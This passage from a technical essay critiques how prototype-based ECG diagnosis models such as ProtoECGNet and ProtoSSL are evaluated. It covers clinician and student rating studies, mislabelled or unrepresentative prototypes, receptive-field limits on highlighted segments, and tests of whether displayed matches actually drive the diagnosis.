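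The cardiologist very probably gave some prototypes a 1 or a 2. If nearly all 1,037 prototypes went into the average, the cardiologist's interval implies a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. With an average of 4.29 and no score below 3, the standard deviation could be at most 0.96. The paper does not break the scores down by diagnosis, so a reader cannot tell whether the poor examples are scattered or belong mostly to a few conditions.

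The average also gives every prototype equal weight, although clinicians would see some far more often than others. Septal hypertrophy, a thickening of the wall between the ventricles, has 18 prototypes but only two positive ECGs in the test set, while the normal ECG has 7 prototypes and 963 positive ECGs. The prototypes a clinician sees in practice could therefore be better or worse than the published average.

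Another problem is that the reviewers scored only the model's own prototypes. Projection can choose only ECGs with the right label, so the natural comparison is with random ECGs from patients with the same diagnosis. If those also averaged about 4, the result would mostly reflect the quality of PTB-XL and would be little evidence that training had found good examples. The label on the screen may also have raised the scores, since a doubtful trace looks more like an infarction when it is labelled as one. Asking reviewers to name the diagnosis from the highlighted segment would have been a harder test.

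### Seven students and twenty cases

Song and colleagues recruited seven final-year students from one US medical school to compare frozen ProtoSSL with a prototype model that the researchers had trained from scratch on PTB-XL's labels. All seven students had finished their core clinical rotations and had formal training in reading ECGs. Both models used one-second windows and 14 prototypes per diagnosis.

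Each student judged the same 20 test ECGs, five each for anterior infarction, right bundle branch block, left bundle branch block and premature ventricular contraction. For each case, the student first saw the two models' prototypes alone and said whether each was a good example of the predicted diagnosis. The student then saw each prototype beside the test ECG and said whether the match was convincing. The researchers adapted this protocol from Davoodi and colleagues (2023). They shuffled the order of the models for each case and did not tell the students which model each prototype came from.

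With seven students and 20 cases, each percentage below rests on 140 judgements.

| Students who answered yes | ProtoSSL, frozen | Model trained on labels | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good example of the diagnosis | 91.4% | 66.4% | 25.0 (14.3 to 35.7) |
| Convincing match | 82.9% | 67.9% | 15.0 (5.0 to 25.0) |

The students also compared the two models directly. They preferred ProtoSSL's prototype in 45.7% of comparisons and the other model's in 17.9%, and called both good in the rest. For matches, they preferred ProtoSSL's in 45.7% of comparisons and the other model's in 25.7%.

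Song and colleagues report *p* = 0.0156 for both differences in the table, the smallest value their test can produce with seven students. The test, a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, uses the size and direction of each student's difference between the two models. If the students had no real preference, each difference would be equally likely to favour either model, which gives 2⁷ = 128 equally likely patterns. The two most extreme patterns, in which all seven favour ProtoSSL or all seven favour the other model, have a combined probability of 2/128, or 0.0156.

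All seven students leaned towards ProtoSSL on both questions, which is good evidence of a consistent preference among them. The *p*-value does not measure how strong the preference was, since it would have been the same if each student had favoured ProtoSSL by only one case. If one student had leaned slightly the other way, the *p*-value would have doubled to 0.031.

The students agreed less about individual examples. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.29, on a scale where 0 means raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 means they always agree. The students answered yes to 77% of the yes-or-no questions overall, so two of them would give the same answer about 65% of the time by chance. A kappa of 0.29 means they actually did so about 75% of the time. One student's judgment of a prototype is therefore a weak guide to what another student would think.

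The test also treats the 20 cases as fixed, so it supports a claim about how students like these would judge the same ECGs. A different set of ECGs could give a different result. The percentages are also based on at most 20 different prototypes per model, and fewer if the same prototype was the best match for several patients. One poor prototype that came up repeatedly could account for much of the gap.

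The students' answers show that the better example of a condition is not always the better match for a new ECG. In one case of anterior infarction, all seven called ProtoSSL's prototype a good example, and six found it a convincing match for the new ECG. Only five called the other model's prototype a good example, but all seven found it a convincing match, apparently because it showed a less typical infarction that was closer to this patient's.

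The study probably understates how much the two judgements differ. In both tasks, the instructions told students to consider whether the waveform was a clear and clinically appropriate example of the diagnosis. That is reasonable for judging an example, but when judging a match it could lead students to give a low rating to a close match that looks unusual. The students had also just rated the same prototype on its own, which may have influenced how they rated the match.

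### What the students' preference can support

The students preferred the less accurate model. Frozen ProtoSSL had a macro-AUROC of 0.881 on PTB-XL, against 0.900 for the model trained on labels. These figures cover all 71 diagnoses, so the order could be different for the four in the study. Still, a hospital that chose between the models by how good their examples looked would have picked the one with the lower macro-AUROC.

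Song and colleagues suggest that this is because training on labels favours prototypes that help to tell diagnoses apart, and the most helpful prototype may not be the most typical one. For instance, left bundle branch block can look like an anterior infarction, so a borderline infarction may be a useful prototype for separating the two. Training without labels favours patterns that recur across the data, which students are more likely to recognise from their courses.

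The comparison cannot confirm this explanation because the two models also learned from different amounts of data. ProtoSSL learned its prototypes from about 8.1 million ECGs and the other model from about 17,400, so the students may have preferred ProtoSSL's prototypes because of the additional data. Student ratings of a model trained with labels on the larger database could have separated the two explanations. The researchers used such a model in their accuracy experiments but did not have the students rate it.

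The students also did not rate fine-tuned ProtoSSL, which was the most accurate prototype model in the study at 0.911. Fine-tuning trains the prototypes further with essentially the same loss as the model the students liked less, so its examples might not keep the typical look of the frozen version. The favourable ratings therefore apply only to the frozen version, but a hospital would have most reason to install the fine-tuned one because it is more accurate.

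Song and colleagues chose 20 cases that both models diagnosed correctly, so that students would not mark down an explanation merely because the diagnosis was wrong. They acknowledge that this may make explanations look better than they would in practice. They also chose cases with one dominant finding. For premature contractions, for example, they excluded ECGs that also showed an infarction, a major conduction problem or pacing. This mostly left out patients with several conditions at once, who are common in PTB-XL and in hospitals.

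The restriction to correct predictions matters less for the students' first question than it seems to, because whether a stored ECG is a good example of left bundle branch block depends only on that ECG and its label. It remains an equally good example when the program shows it to support a false diagnosis of left bundle branch block. A clinician therefore can't tell from a prototype's representativeness that the program is wrong about the patient. A very typical example could even make the mistake more persuasive.

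### The textbook swap

If a hospital installed ProtoECGNet but replaced the picture shown for every prototype with an ECG from a cardiology textbook that shows the same diagnosis, the stored vectors, similarity scores, weights and probabilities would stay the same.

Suppose the prototype ECGs shown on screen were replaced with textbook examples, while the program's calculations stayed the same. Reviewers' scores for representativeness would rise towards 5, because textbook editors choose typical ECGs, and scores for clarity would rise too. The program would make the same diagnoses as before, including the same mistakes. Its explanations would be worse, because it would present each similarity score as a comparison with the ECG on screen when it had actually compared the patient's ECG with someone else's. Reviewers would have no way of noticing this, so they can rate an ECG as highly representative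 even when it played no part in the diagnosis.

The reviewers' scores are not evidence that the picture shows the ECG whose encoding the model uses. One could object that the swap would be a fraud and that projection exists to prevent it. In an honest implementation, the picture and the encoding do match, but the projection step ensures this, and an engineer can check that step in the code.

Match ratings are somewhat harder to inflate this way, since a textbook infarction may look quite unlike the patient's. But with a large enough library, the hospital could select the textbook ECG that looks most like each new patient's to the human eye. Match ratings would then rise too, again without any change in the model.

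In Song and colleagues' EchoNext experiment, ProtoSSL worked about as well when the researchers chose its reference ECGs regardless of diagnosis, which is close to the reverse of the swap. Accuracy was also nearly the same with prototypes that they never tied to a real ECG. Reviewers would presumably reject many of the ECGs chosen regardless of diagnosis, and they would have nothing to look at for the prototypes without a real ECG.

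### Noisy, mislabelled and absurd prototypes

Ratings are still useful for catching bad prototypes. Suppose a training ECG shows left bundle branch block but is labelled "anterior infarction". Projection may make a segment of it an infarction prototype. New patients with left bundle branch block will then match it closely, and the match will raise the model's estimate of their probability of infarction. Training won't reveal the error, because the loss is calculated as if the label were correct. A cardiologist who sees the trace with "anterior infarction" written above it could spot the error in seconds.

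Such errors are likely in any large collection. In PTB-XL, up to two cardiologists annotated each recording, according to *Bridging Performance Gaps for ECG Foundation Models* (2025), so some recordings may have had no second opinion. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021) lists the usual sources of error as automatic label extraction, ambiguous cases and human mistakes. It adds that models may memorise wrong labels and that finding individual errors by hand is slow, so it proposes sorting the data so that reviewers see the most clearly mislabelled items first.

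Reviewers can also set priorities by checking the prototypes first. ProtoECGNet's prototypes come from at most 1,037 of roughly 17,400 training ECGs, so this means checking no more than 6% of the training set. Errors in these ECGs also matter more than errors in others. An ordinary training ECG is one of thousands that influence the model, whereas the model compares every new patient's ECG with each prototype and may display a mislabelled one as the reason for a diagnosis.

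Sethi and colleagues' reviewers identified ECGs with label errors, and the researchers excluded them from the published averages. The paper does not say how many there were or whether the researchers also removed them from the model. The averages therefore describe only prototypes that had passed the check for label errors, which is the most valuable part of a review. Reporting the number of label errors would have been more informative than reporting the averages more precisely.

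Noise is another fault that people can see. *Diffusion-Based Electrocardiography Noise Quantification via Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes PTB-XL's notes on noise, which mark each lead for baseline drift, static noise, bursts of noise and electrode problems. A developer could use these notes to screen prototypes automatically, but they are imperfect too. The study removed recordings from its "clean" set because their notes seemed to be wrong. Both of ProtoECGNet's reviewers gave its prototypes high clarity scores, which suggests that noise is not widespread in them.

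Reviewers can also catch absurd prototypes that projection allows, such as a window of normal beats representing "premature ventricular contraction". The cardiologist very probably gave some low scores, and these may include cases like this.

A clinician's review can't catch every wrong label. An ECG can look like a textbook case of old infarction when the patient's heart muscle has no scar, because other conditions can produce similar Q waves. A reviewer who sees only the trace would call it highly representative even though the label is wrong. Confirming the label takes evidence from outside the ECG, such as a heart scan.

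### Whom a typical example represents

After a developer removes the faulty prototypes, a higher average score is not necessarily better. Suppose that a fifth of patients with some diagnosis have an unusual ECG. A set of 18 prototypes that reflected this would include about four unusual ones. If reviewers gave each typical prototype a 5 and each unusual one a 2, the set would average 4.3. A set of 18 typical prototypes would average 5 but leave a fifth of the patients without a close example. Clinicians also find these patients' ECGs the hardest to read, so a similar past case might help most with them.

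The orthogonality term in ProtoECGNet's loss encourages variety among prototypes, so some of those the internist scored lower may add useful variety rather than being poor choices. To tell the difference, a study would need to ask reviewers a further question, such as whether the ECG shows a genuine but uncommon form of the diagnosis.

Song and colleagues warn that for rare diagnoses with few positive ECGs to choose from, the nearest one may be "atypical, noisy, or representative of only one manifestation" of the disease. They have not checked whether ProtoSSL's fixed quota of prototypes left any diagnosis with correctly labeled examples that show little of the disease. The student study couldn't detect this because it used four common diagnoses with distinctive shapes.

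What a typical ECG looks like also depends on the patient's age and sex. The standard criteria for an acute infarction require the ST segment in V2 and V3 to rise by at least 2 millimetres in men aged 40 or over, 2.5 in younger men and 1.5 in women. A prototype that looks typical because its ST segments are very high may be more typical of men. The ECG of a woman with a real infarction could resemble it less, both in the clinician's judgement and in the model's similarity score. Neither rating study reports the age or sex of the patients whose ECGs supplied the prototypes, or compares ratings between groups.

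Clinicians may not notice such a mismatch from the trace. *A deep learning phenome wide association study of the electrocardiogram* notes that deep-learning models can detect age and sex from an ECG, along with kidney disease and other conditions that cardiologists do not traditionally read from it. A network that encodes sex could match patients mostly with others of the same sex. This might help, or it might produce poor matches for a group with few training examples. A reviewer who sees one prototype at a time, without the patient's details, can't tell which is happening.

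PTB-XL is also limited geographically, since all of its recordings come from the Berlin area, and Sethi and colleagues say they have not tested the model on other populations. The patients' ages range from 0 to 95, but some ages may have too few ECGs to supply good prototypes.

The clearest evidence that prototypes can fail to cover a group comes from children's ECGs. Song and colleagues trained ProtoSSL's 1,000 prototypes only on adults, then applied the frozen model to children. Its AUROC was 0.776, compared with 0.790 for a prototype model trained on children. With 7,500 adult-trained prototypes, the frozen model also reached 0.790. The researchers attribute the initial gap to patterns that are common in children but rare in adults, which a small set leaves out. The experiment measured accuracy, but nobody has asked paediatric cardiologists whether the examples also became more typical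 of children.

### Prototypes and hospital diagnoses

If a diagnosis covers several kinds of patient, different prototypes under the same label might represent different kinds. Some of ProtoECGNet's developers examined this idea in *Prototype Learning to Create Refined Interpretable Digital Phenotypes from ECGs*. They ran the model, without retraining it, on ECGs from MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital patients. For each admission, they took the first ECG, found the prototypes that matched it best, and looked up the patient's discharge diagnoses.

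They then tested whether patients who matched a given prototype were more likely than others to have a given hospital diagnosis. The odds ratio measures the strength of this link. If 30 of 100 patients who match a prototype have heart failure, the odds are 30 to 70. If 100 of 1,000 other patients have it, the odds are 100 to 900, and the ratio of the two is about 3.9. Individual prototypes had stronger links to hospital diagnoses than did either the model's final ECG diagnoses or the terms that software had extracted from the computer-generated ECG reports.

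This suggests that the choice of prototype carries information beyond the label. However, some of the effect may be due to chance, because dividing patients among a thousand prototypes creates much smaller groups than dividing them among 71 diagnoses, and small groups are more likely to produce extreme odds ratios.

The researchers also looked for labels under which some prototypes had a significant link to a hospital diagnosis and others did not. In these mixed cases, the prototypes were further apart in the latent space, with an average cosine distance of 0.245 compared with 0.228 elsewhere. They conclude that the model had learned clinically meaningful variations within a diagnosis. The direction of the difference supports this conclusion, but the difference is small compared with the standard deviation within each group, which is about 0.05. Mixed cases were also rare, at 870 of about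 74,600 combinations.

The researchers also predicted hospital diagnoses from the ECG. Adding prototype information to the model's final diagnoses raised the AUROC from 0.81 to 0.91 for heart failure, from 0.81 to 0.89 for atrial fibrillation and from 0.69 to 0.77 for sepsis. These gains are large, but the prototype information included the prototypes' full vectors, which hold far more detail than a list of diagnoses. An ordinary network's vectors might have raised the AUROC as much, and the researchers did not make that comparison.

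The sepsis result shows a limit of representativeness ratings. Clinicians do not normally diagnose sepsis from an ECG, so when they rate a prototype as typical of its heart diagnosis, they are not assessing its link to sepsis. That link may be indirect. For example, sepsis often raises the heart rate, and older or sicker patients have higher rates of many diseases. The association tests did not adjust for age or sex, so two prototypes of the same heart condition could differ in their links to sepsis because one tends to match older patients.

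MIMIC-IV has no cardiologists' readings of its ECGs, so the researchers could not check whether patients who matched a prototype really had that prototype's ECG diagnosis. They also did not ask clinicians to compare prototypes that shared a label but had different links to hospital diagnoses, so we don't know whether clinicians could see how those prototypes differ.

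## Whether the displayed case carries the decision

After the textbook swap, ratings cannot show whether the displayed ECG contributed to the diagnosis, and clinicians cannot tell by looking at the two traces. Engineers can investigate this question of faithfulness by examining the model's structure and weights, and by altering the input to see how the output changes.

An explanation can be true and still leave out most of what mattered. If a program adds a thousand numbers and shows the reader only one, that number did contribute to the total, but the reader learns little about why the total is what it is.

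### The argument for faithfulness by design

Sethi and colleagues call ProtoECGNet's explanations "faithful by design" because the model derives them from similarity to real training examples. Song and colleagues argue the same for prototype models in general, on the ground that the objects that support the prediction are also the ones the reader sees. Spelled out, the argument needs three premises:

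1. The output depends on the ECG only through the similarity scores.
2. The prototypes on display account for most of the output.
3. The highlighted stretch of signal is the stretch the model compared.

If all three hold, a clinician who sees the highlighted match sees most of what produced the diagnosis.

The design guarantees that the output depends only on the similarity scores. ProtoECGNet's final classifier takes 1,037 of these scores as its only input, and ProtoSSL's classifiers take 994 on PTB-XL. An engineer with the scores and the weights could reproduce every probability without the ECG, which no post hoc heat map makes possible.

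But the guarantee covers the full list of scores, and ProtoECGNet's published examples show only the strongest match. The design doesn't ensure that this match contributed much to the decision, or that the highlight marks the right part of the signal. Both need to be checked for each trained model.

### How much one match contributes

In the invented four-prototype model described earlier, the best match supplies 41% of the evidence if the signs of the contributions are ignored. It added 3.6 points, and the four contributions have sizes of 3.6, 1.2, 1.5 and 2.4, which add up to 8.7. Dividing 3.6 by the model's signed total of 0.9 is less useful because two of the other matches count against the diagnosis and shrink that total, giving 400%, which makes no sense as a share.

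Even that figure can overstate the match's contribution. If the average patient scores 8 on the same prototype, the prototype adds 3.2 points for the average patient and 3.6 for this one, so only 0.4 points come from this patient's above-average score. A fair measure of a match's contribution is therefore its weight multiplied by the difference between the patient's score and the average score.

Neither ECG paper reports what share of the decision comes from the displayed case. Sethi and colleagues give the score for the infarction example but not its weight. ProtoECGNet penalizes weights that link a diagnosis to other diagnoses' prototypes, which should make the decision depend more on the diagnosis's own prototypes. The researchers tuned the penalty's strength for accuracy, but the paper does not report the value they chose or how many of these weights remained. Even if none remained, a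 morphology diagnosis would still depend on 18 prototypes of its own, and the reader sees only one of them.

ProtoSSL has no selective penalty. On PTB-XL, each diagnosis draws on 14 prototypes of its own and 980 that belong to other diagnoses. Song and colleagues examined the weights on EchoNext, where 12 diagnoses with 14 prototypes each give 168 scores. They compared the two kinds of weight with this ratio:

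ratio = exp(β⁺) / exp(β⁻)

Here β⁺ is the weight on a diagnosis's own prototypes and β⁻ is the weight on all the others. The exponential of a weight is an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of the diagnosis change when one score rises by one unit and the rest stay the same. Song and colleagues standardise the scores first, so one unit is one standard deviation. The ratio was 1.029 with the full training set and 1.004 with 256 training ECGs.

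Suppose that the weights on other diagnoses' prototypes average zero, so that one of the diagnosis's own prototypes has an odds ratio of 1.029. If a patient's probability of the diagnosis is 50%, a rise of one standard deviation in the score on that prototype increases it to 50.7%, and a rise of three, which would be an exceptionally close match, increases it to 52.1%. If all 14 of the diagnosis's own scores rise by one standard deviation together, the probability reaches 60%. On this assumption, the 14 prototypes together have a considerable effect, but no single match could determine the decision.

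Song and colleagues give two reasons why the ratio is so close to 1. First, the classifier uses regularisation, a penalty on large weights, which pushes every weight towards zero and so every odds ratio towards 1. They set this penalty about 2,000 times stronger than their software's default. Second, diagnoses overlap, so a prototype with a raised ST segment can be evidence for several kinds of infarction, and a lack of resemblance to normal rhythm can be evidence for a pacemaker. They also point out that the diagnosis's own prototypes had the larger weights in every run. Their *p*-value of 2.84 × 10⁻¹⁴ is the chance of 45 heads in 45 coin tosses, which matches nine training-set sizes with five random seeds each. The runs share data, so they are not independent, but the direction of the difference is clear.

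The first reason is valid but limited. The ratio depends only on the difference between the two weights, so quite different models can have the same published ratio. If a diagnosis's own prototypes have a weight of 0.030 and the others 0.001, the ratio is 1.029 and each of its own prototypes counts thirty times as much as each of the others. If the weights are 0.130 and 0.101, the ratio is still 1.029, but the two kinds of prototype count almost equally, and the 154 others would together make up most of the total.

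Yet this kind of regularisation also spreads evidence across similar prototypes, because the penalty grows with the square of each weight. If two prototypes are near-duplicates, giving both a weight of 0.2 adds a penalty of 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, while giving one of them a weight of 0.4 adds 0.16. Regularisation therefore explains the small weights, but each match still contributes less to the decision because the weight is divided among similar prototypes.

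The overlap between diagnoses is another reason against showing only one match. If prototypes for other diagnoses provide legitimate evidence, an explanation that omits them is incomplete. Song and colleagues describe the ideal reason for a prediction as "this looks more like that positive example than those other examples", and a clinician who sees only the positive example cannot check that comparison.

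The accuracy results are consistent with a decision spread over many matches. On EchoNext, frozen ProtoSSL had an AUROC of 0.796 with 7 prototypes per diagnosis and 0.824 with 83. Seven per diagnosis are enough for most of the accuracy, so a short list of matches may still be workable. But each model has its own fitted weights, so the 0.796 does not show that the top seven matches of the largest model would reproduce its decisions.

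### How many matches would guarantee the prediction

*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to calculate how many matches a reader would need to see before the prediction could not have been different. An abductive explanation is a set of facts about a case that guarantees the prediction, so any other case with the same facts would get the same prediction. Soria and colleagues state these facts in terms of the network's internal comparisons with its prototypes, whereas earlier work used pixels.

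They show why the top match alone can mislead with an invented classifier that tells emperor penguins from royal penguins. It has five prototypes, and one photograph gets these scores:

| Prototype | Score | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back, white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
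| Royal crest | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The totals are 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the classifier predicts a royal penguin and shows the royal beak as its reason. A second photograph could have the same scores, except for a 6 for the emperor beak and a 7 for the emperor neck patch. The total for royal would still be 115, but emperor would total 137, so the prediction would change to emperor. The royal beak would still be the best match, with a score of 8, so a reader who saw only the top match would see the same reason for both predictions.

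To find a sufficient set, the method starts with the best match and fixes its score. Each unseen score could be anything from zero up to the lowest score shown, since a higher score would already have been shown. The method gives each unseen score the value in that range that is worst for the prediction. If the prediction stays the same, the set is sufficient. If not, the method adds the next-best match and repeats the test.

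The four-prototype ECG model is a convenient test. Its scores were 9 and 6 for the two infarction examples (weights 0.4 and 0.2), 4 for the normal ECG (weight −0.6) and 3 for left bundle branch block (weight −0.5). A weighted total above zero means a probability above 50%. For simplicity, we assume that scores cannot be negative.

| Matches the reader sees | Points from these | Worst case for the rest | Lowest possible total |
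|---|---|---|---|
| Infarction A | 3.6 | −9.9 | −6.3 |
| Infarction A and B | 4.8 | −6.6 | −1.8 |
| Infarction A and B, normal ECG | 2.4 | −2.0 | 0.4 |

Two good infarction matches do not guarantee the diagnosis, because a strong enough resemblance to a normal ECG could overturn it. The reader therefore also needs to see how closely the patient's ECG resembles a normal one. A display that shows only examples of the predicted diagnosis leaves this out.

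Soria and colleagues ran the method on ProtoPNet models for seven collections of images. The ten best matches were usually not enough for a guarantee. Davoodi and colleagues, whose protocol the ProtoSSL study adapted, showed people ten matches in one of their tests. A guarantee took an average of 8.8 matches for handwritten digits and 239 for photographs of 200 bird species, where the network started with about 2,000 prototypes. Wrong predictions needed more matches than correct ones. For cars, the averages were 141 and 12. This suggests that a long explanation could be a warning sign, although a clinician would need to see the number of matches and know what was normal.

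The researchers also tried to shorten the explanations with geometry. Prototypes have fixed positions in the latent space, so knowing how far an image region lies from one prototype limits how far it can lie from the others. On the small photographs in CIFAR-10, this reduced the comparisons between regions and prototypes needed for correct predictions from 36.9 to 6.6. For birds, correct predictions still needed 671 comparisons. Soria and colleagues conclude that people arguably cannot interpret explanations of this size.

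A guarantee is a very strict standard, though, because the worst case may combine scores that no real image could produce, such as perfect matches to both a normal ECG and an infarction. A failed guarantee therefore does not prove that the top ten matches contributed little, or that any real patient with the same matches would get a different diagnosis. The experiments also used only images with one correct class each. ECG models have more prototypes per decision and an independent threshold for each diagnosis, so their numbers could be larger or smaller. But in any model that adds up many scores, including these, the largest one does not determine the total.

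### The signal behind a highlighted second

ProtoECGNet highlights 0.94 seconds for a morphology prototype because the prototype covers three of the branch's 32 positions. Sethi and colleagues describe this stretch as the exact window that projection selected.

That figure is calculated as if each position summarized only its own 1/32 of the recording. In a convolutional network, each position draws on a much wider stretch, called its receptive field. Stacking filters widens this field. A filter three samples wide combines three neighbouring values. A second filter that combines three neighbouring outputs of the first draws on five samples, and a third draws on seven. The field grows faster when a layer moves in steps of two, because neighbouring values in later layers are then farther apart in the original signal.

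The model xECGArch, which detects atrial fibrillation, was built around this property. Goettling, Hammer and colleagues (2024), in *xECGArch*, give the formula for the width of the field:

*r* = 1 + Σ (*k*ₗ − 1) × *s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₗ₋₁

Here *k*ₗ is the width of the filter in layer *l*, and the *s* values are the step sizes of all the layers before it. ProtoECGNet uses a slightly modified ResNet-18, a common design with 17 filter layers and one pooling layer before its final map. With the standard widths and steps along the time axis, the sum is as follows.

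| Part of the network | Calculation | Samples added |
|---|---|---|
| First filter, 7 wide | 6 × 1 | 6 |
| Pooling, 3 wide | 2 × 2 | 4 |
| First group of four filters, each 3 wide | 4 × 2 × 4 | 32 |
| Second group | 2 × 4 + 3 × 2 × 8 | 56 |
| Third group | 2 × 8 + 3 × 2 × 16 | 112 |
| Fourth group | 2 × 16 + 3 × 2 × 32 | 224 |

Adding the initial 1 gives 435 samples, or 4.35 seconds at ProtoECGNet's 100 samples per second. Neighbouring positions are 32 samples apart, so three consecutive positions cover 435 + 64 = 499 samples, or nearly five seconds. The step sizes fit the published design, since 1,000 samples divided by 32 gives 31.25, which rounds up to the 32 positions that Sethi and colleagues report.

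The highlighted 0.94 seconds is therefore less than a fifth of the signal that can affect the comparison. At a pulse of 60, the highlight covers about one of the five beats the network can use. In the infarction example, the highlight in the new ECG runs from 5 to 5.9 seconds, but the encoding can depend on anything from roughly 3 to 8 seconds. The highlight in the old ECG starts at 8.9 seconds, but the encoding can depend on everything from about 7 seconds to the end of the recording, plus the blank padding the network adds after it.

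The score can draw on even more of the recording, because the morphology branch averages the five best positions for each prototype. Five adjacent positions cover 627 samples, or 6.3 seconds, and positions that are spread out can cover the whole recording. The problem affects only the 936 morphology prototypes, because the model compares whole recordings for the other 101.

The wider field may help with premature contractions, since five seconds of signal normally include the neighbouring beats. The network may well use the timing that a cardiologist would use. But the explanation would then show the shape of one beat, and a reader could not tell that the model had partly relied on the gap before it.

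Song and colleagues raise this problem with ProtoECGNet and also give the best reply to it, which is that the samples within a receptive field do not all have equal influence. With two stacked filters three samples wide, the middle sample reaches the output by three routes, its neighbours by two each, and the samples at the edges by one each. Over many layers, the routes concentrate in the middle, so the effective receptive field, the part with real influence, is likely to be much narrower than the arithmetic limit.

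So the five seconds are an upper bound, and the highlight could be roughly right, but neither paper reports measuring the effective field for ProtoECGNet. The number of routes does not alone determine that field, because training sets the strength of each route. If the gap before a beat helps predict the label, training can strengthen the routes that carry that information. The effective field could then be narrow for a bundle branch block and wide for a premature contraction.

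### Encoding each stretch separately

One remedy is to build a network with a narrower receptive field. xECGArch has two networks, and Goettling and colleagues set the filter widths and steps of one so that each final position covers 0.6 seconds, or at most one beat at a pulse of 100. The other network covers all ten seconds. In detecting atrial fibrillation on test ECGs, the narrow network was right 94.0% of the time and the wide one 95.0%. Atrial fibrillation disturbs both the shape of the signal and its rhythm, so accuracy may fall more for other diagnoses.

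ProtoSSL's more direct remedy is to encode each one-second window separately, so the network has only 100 samples to work with, however wide its receptive field. Song and colleagues also scale the voltages with fixed values from the training set instead of values from the patient's recording, so the scaling adds no information about the other nine seconds.

For ProtoSSL, the highlighted second is the stretch the model compared. Song and colleagues make the stronger claim that the highlighted region is "exactly what the model is using to drive its prediction". That is true of the displayed score, but on PTB-XL the prediction also uses 993 other scores, whose best matches may lie anywhere in the recording. An accurate highlight does not make the displayed match more important to the total.

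The remedy makes the explanation more faithful by removing context the model could otherwise use, but the model then has to recognise a premature beat mostly by its shape.

*Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) reviews earlier benchmarks on photographs in which changing pixels outside a prototype's highlighted region altered the prototype's score. The highlight therefore left out some of what the score depended on. The paper calls an explanation region-faithful if the evidence it assigns to a region comes from that region alone. Its proposed audit tests for this by encoding each highlighted region with the rest of the picture removed and measuring how much accuracy remains.

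A ProtoPNet model's accuracy on bird photographs fell from 82.9% to 42.6% when it was given only isolated regions. Part of the drop could come from unfamiliarity, since the network had never processed isolated regions before, so the researchers retrained its last layers on them. Accuracy rose only to 54.3%. In a separate test, they replaced the highlighted region with a plain colour and kept the rest of the picture. On average, 84% of the evidence the model had assigned to a region remained after the region was replaced.

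These figures should not be applied to ProtoECGNet, because Tomczyk and colleagues tested vision transformers, in which every region exchanges information with every other. ProtoECGNet's filters mix signal only within the receptive field, and most strongly near its centre. An engineer could still easily run the same audit by cutting out the highlighted second, encoding it alone and comparing the new score with the old one. A large change would show either that the original score depended on signal outside the highlight or that the network handles short fragments badly. Retraining would help to distinguish between these explanations.

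Tomczyk and colleagues also built a classifier that passes their audit by design. It encodes each part of an object separately, much as ProtoSSL does with windows, but it also scores pairs of parts and lists them as pairs in the explanation. On three collections of photographs, isolating the parts made the classifier 0.7 to 3.2 percentage points less accurate. Adding the pairs recovered some of the lost accuracy, especially for pictures that were hard to classify from single parts.

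A similar approach might suit ECGs. One window could hold an abnormal beat and another the normal beat before it, and the model could show its score for the interval between them. The reader would then see the timing as well as the shape. None of the ECG models described here does this.

### Testing an explanation by altering the ECG

A perturbation test shows what actually affects the output, whereas weights and receptive fields show only what could. The tester changes part of the input, runs the model again and records how the output changes. In a deletion test, the tester removes the signal that the explanation marks as important. If the explanation is right, this should change the output more than removing other signal of the same length.

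It is hard to remove something from an ECG without adding something else. Goettling and colleagues showed this when they compared 13 heat-map methods on xECGArch. Each method ranked the samples of an ECG by importance. The researchers altered the samples in that order, a few at a time, and tracked how fast the model's error grew. They scored each result from 0 to 1, with higher scores for rankings that damaged the prediction sooner.

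They altered the samples in two ways, by setting them to zero and by replacing them with a straight line between the remaining samples on either side. Here are the results for two of the heat-map methods on the ten-second network, with a random order for comparison.

| How the samples were altered | Deep Taylor decomposition | Input times gradient | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.817 | 0.240 | 0.087 |
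| Set to zero | 0.306 | 0.712 | 0.303 |

Deep Taylor decomposition looks excellent when parts of the signal are replaced with straight lines. When they are replaced with zeros, it looks no better than a random order, and input times gradient performs best by a wide margin. Both tests used the same network and heat maps.

Goettling and colleagues trust the results more when samples are replaced with straight lines than with zeros, and replacing samples in random order supports this preference. Zeros create sudden jumps that were absent from the network's training data, so even zeros placed at random raised the error from the start. With straight lines, the researchers could replace about 70% of the samples at random before the error changed much. The large effect of zeros therefore reflects both general damage to the signal and the loss of the information in those samples.

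Straight lines also have a weakness in atrial fibrillation, where small irregular waves replace the P waves. A straight line removes the irregular waves but doesn't restore the P waves, so the result still doesn't look like a normal ECG. Goettling and colleagues suggest that an ideal test would swap the characteristic features of the two classes.

The same difficulty would arise with a prototype's highlight, which covers a whole second. Replacing that second with a straight line usually erases a beat and leaves a pause, which is itself abnormal and might change ProtoECGNet's rhythm scores. For a premature contraction, a better test would replace the premature beat with a normal beat from the same patient, at the normal time. A patient with bundle branch block may have no normal beat to copy, so the tester would need a synthetic one.

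Repeated beats also make the results harder to interpret. If a tester removes one beat from an ECG with left bundle branch block, the probability hardly changes, because the next beat matches the prototype almost as well. This small change doesn't show that the highlighted beat was unimportant, and the tester would have to alter every beat to see the effect. If an ECG has only one premature contraction, removing that highlighted beat should change the probability a lot, and a small change would be a reason to doubt the explanation.

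The reverse test keeps the highlighted second and alters everything else. For ProtoSSL, the displayed score cannot fall, because the window's encoding stays the same and the model keeps the best match. It could rise if the altered signal matched better. For ProtoECGNet, the score could fall because the encoding depends on signal outside the highlight, or because the four other positions in the average lost their matches. The tester would need to check the highlighted position's score alone to tell which.

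Developers can test how much the displayed prototype matters by replacing its score with that score's average over all patients, leaving the other scores as they are, and recomputing the probability. Because the ECG itself is unchanged, the test introduces no artificial jumps or pauses, and it requires only the stored scores and weights. Developers could run it on every ECG in a test set and report how often the diagnosis changes. Repeating it with the top three or top ten matches would show how many a display needs to include. Neither Sethi and colleagues nor Song and colleagues report such a test, so it is still unknown how much of either model's decision rests on the displayed case.

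## Whether the model and the clinician see the same likeness

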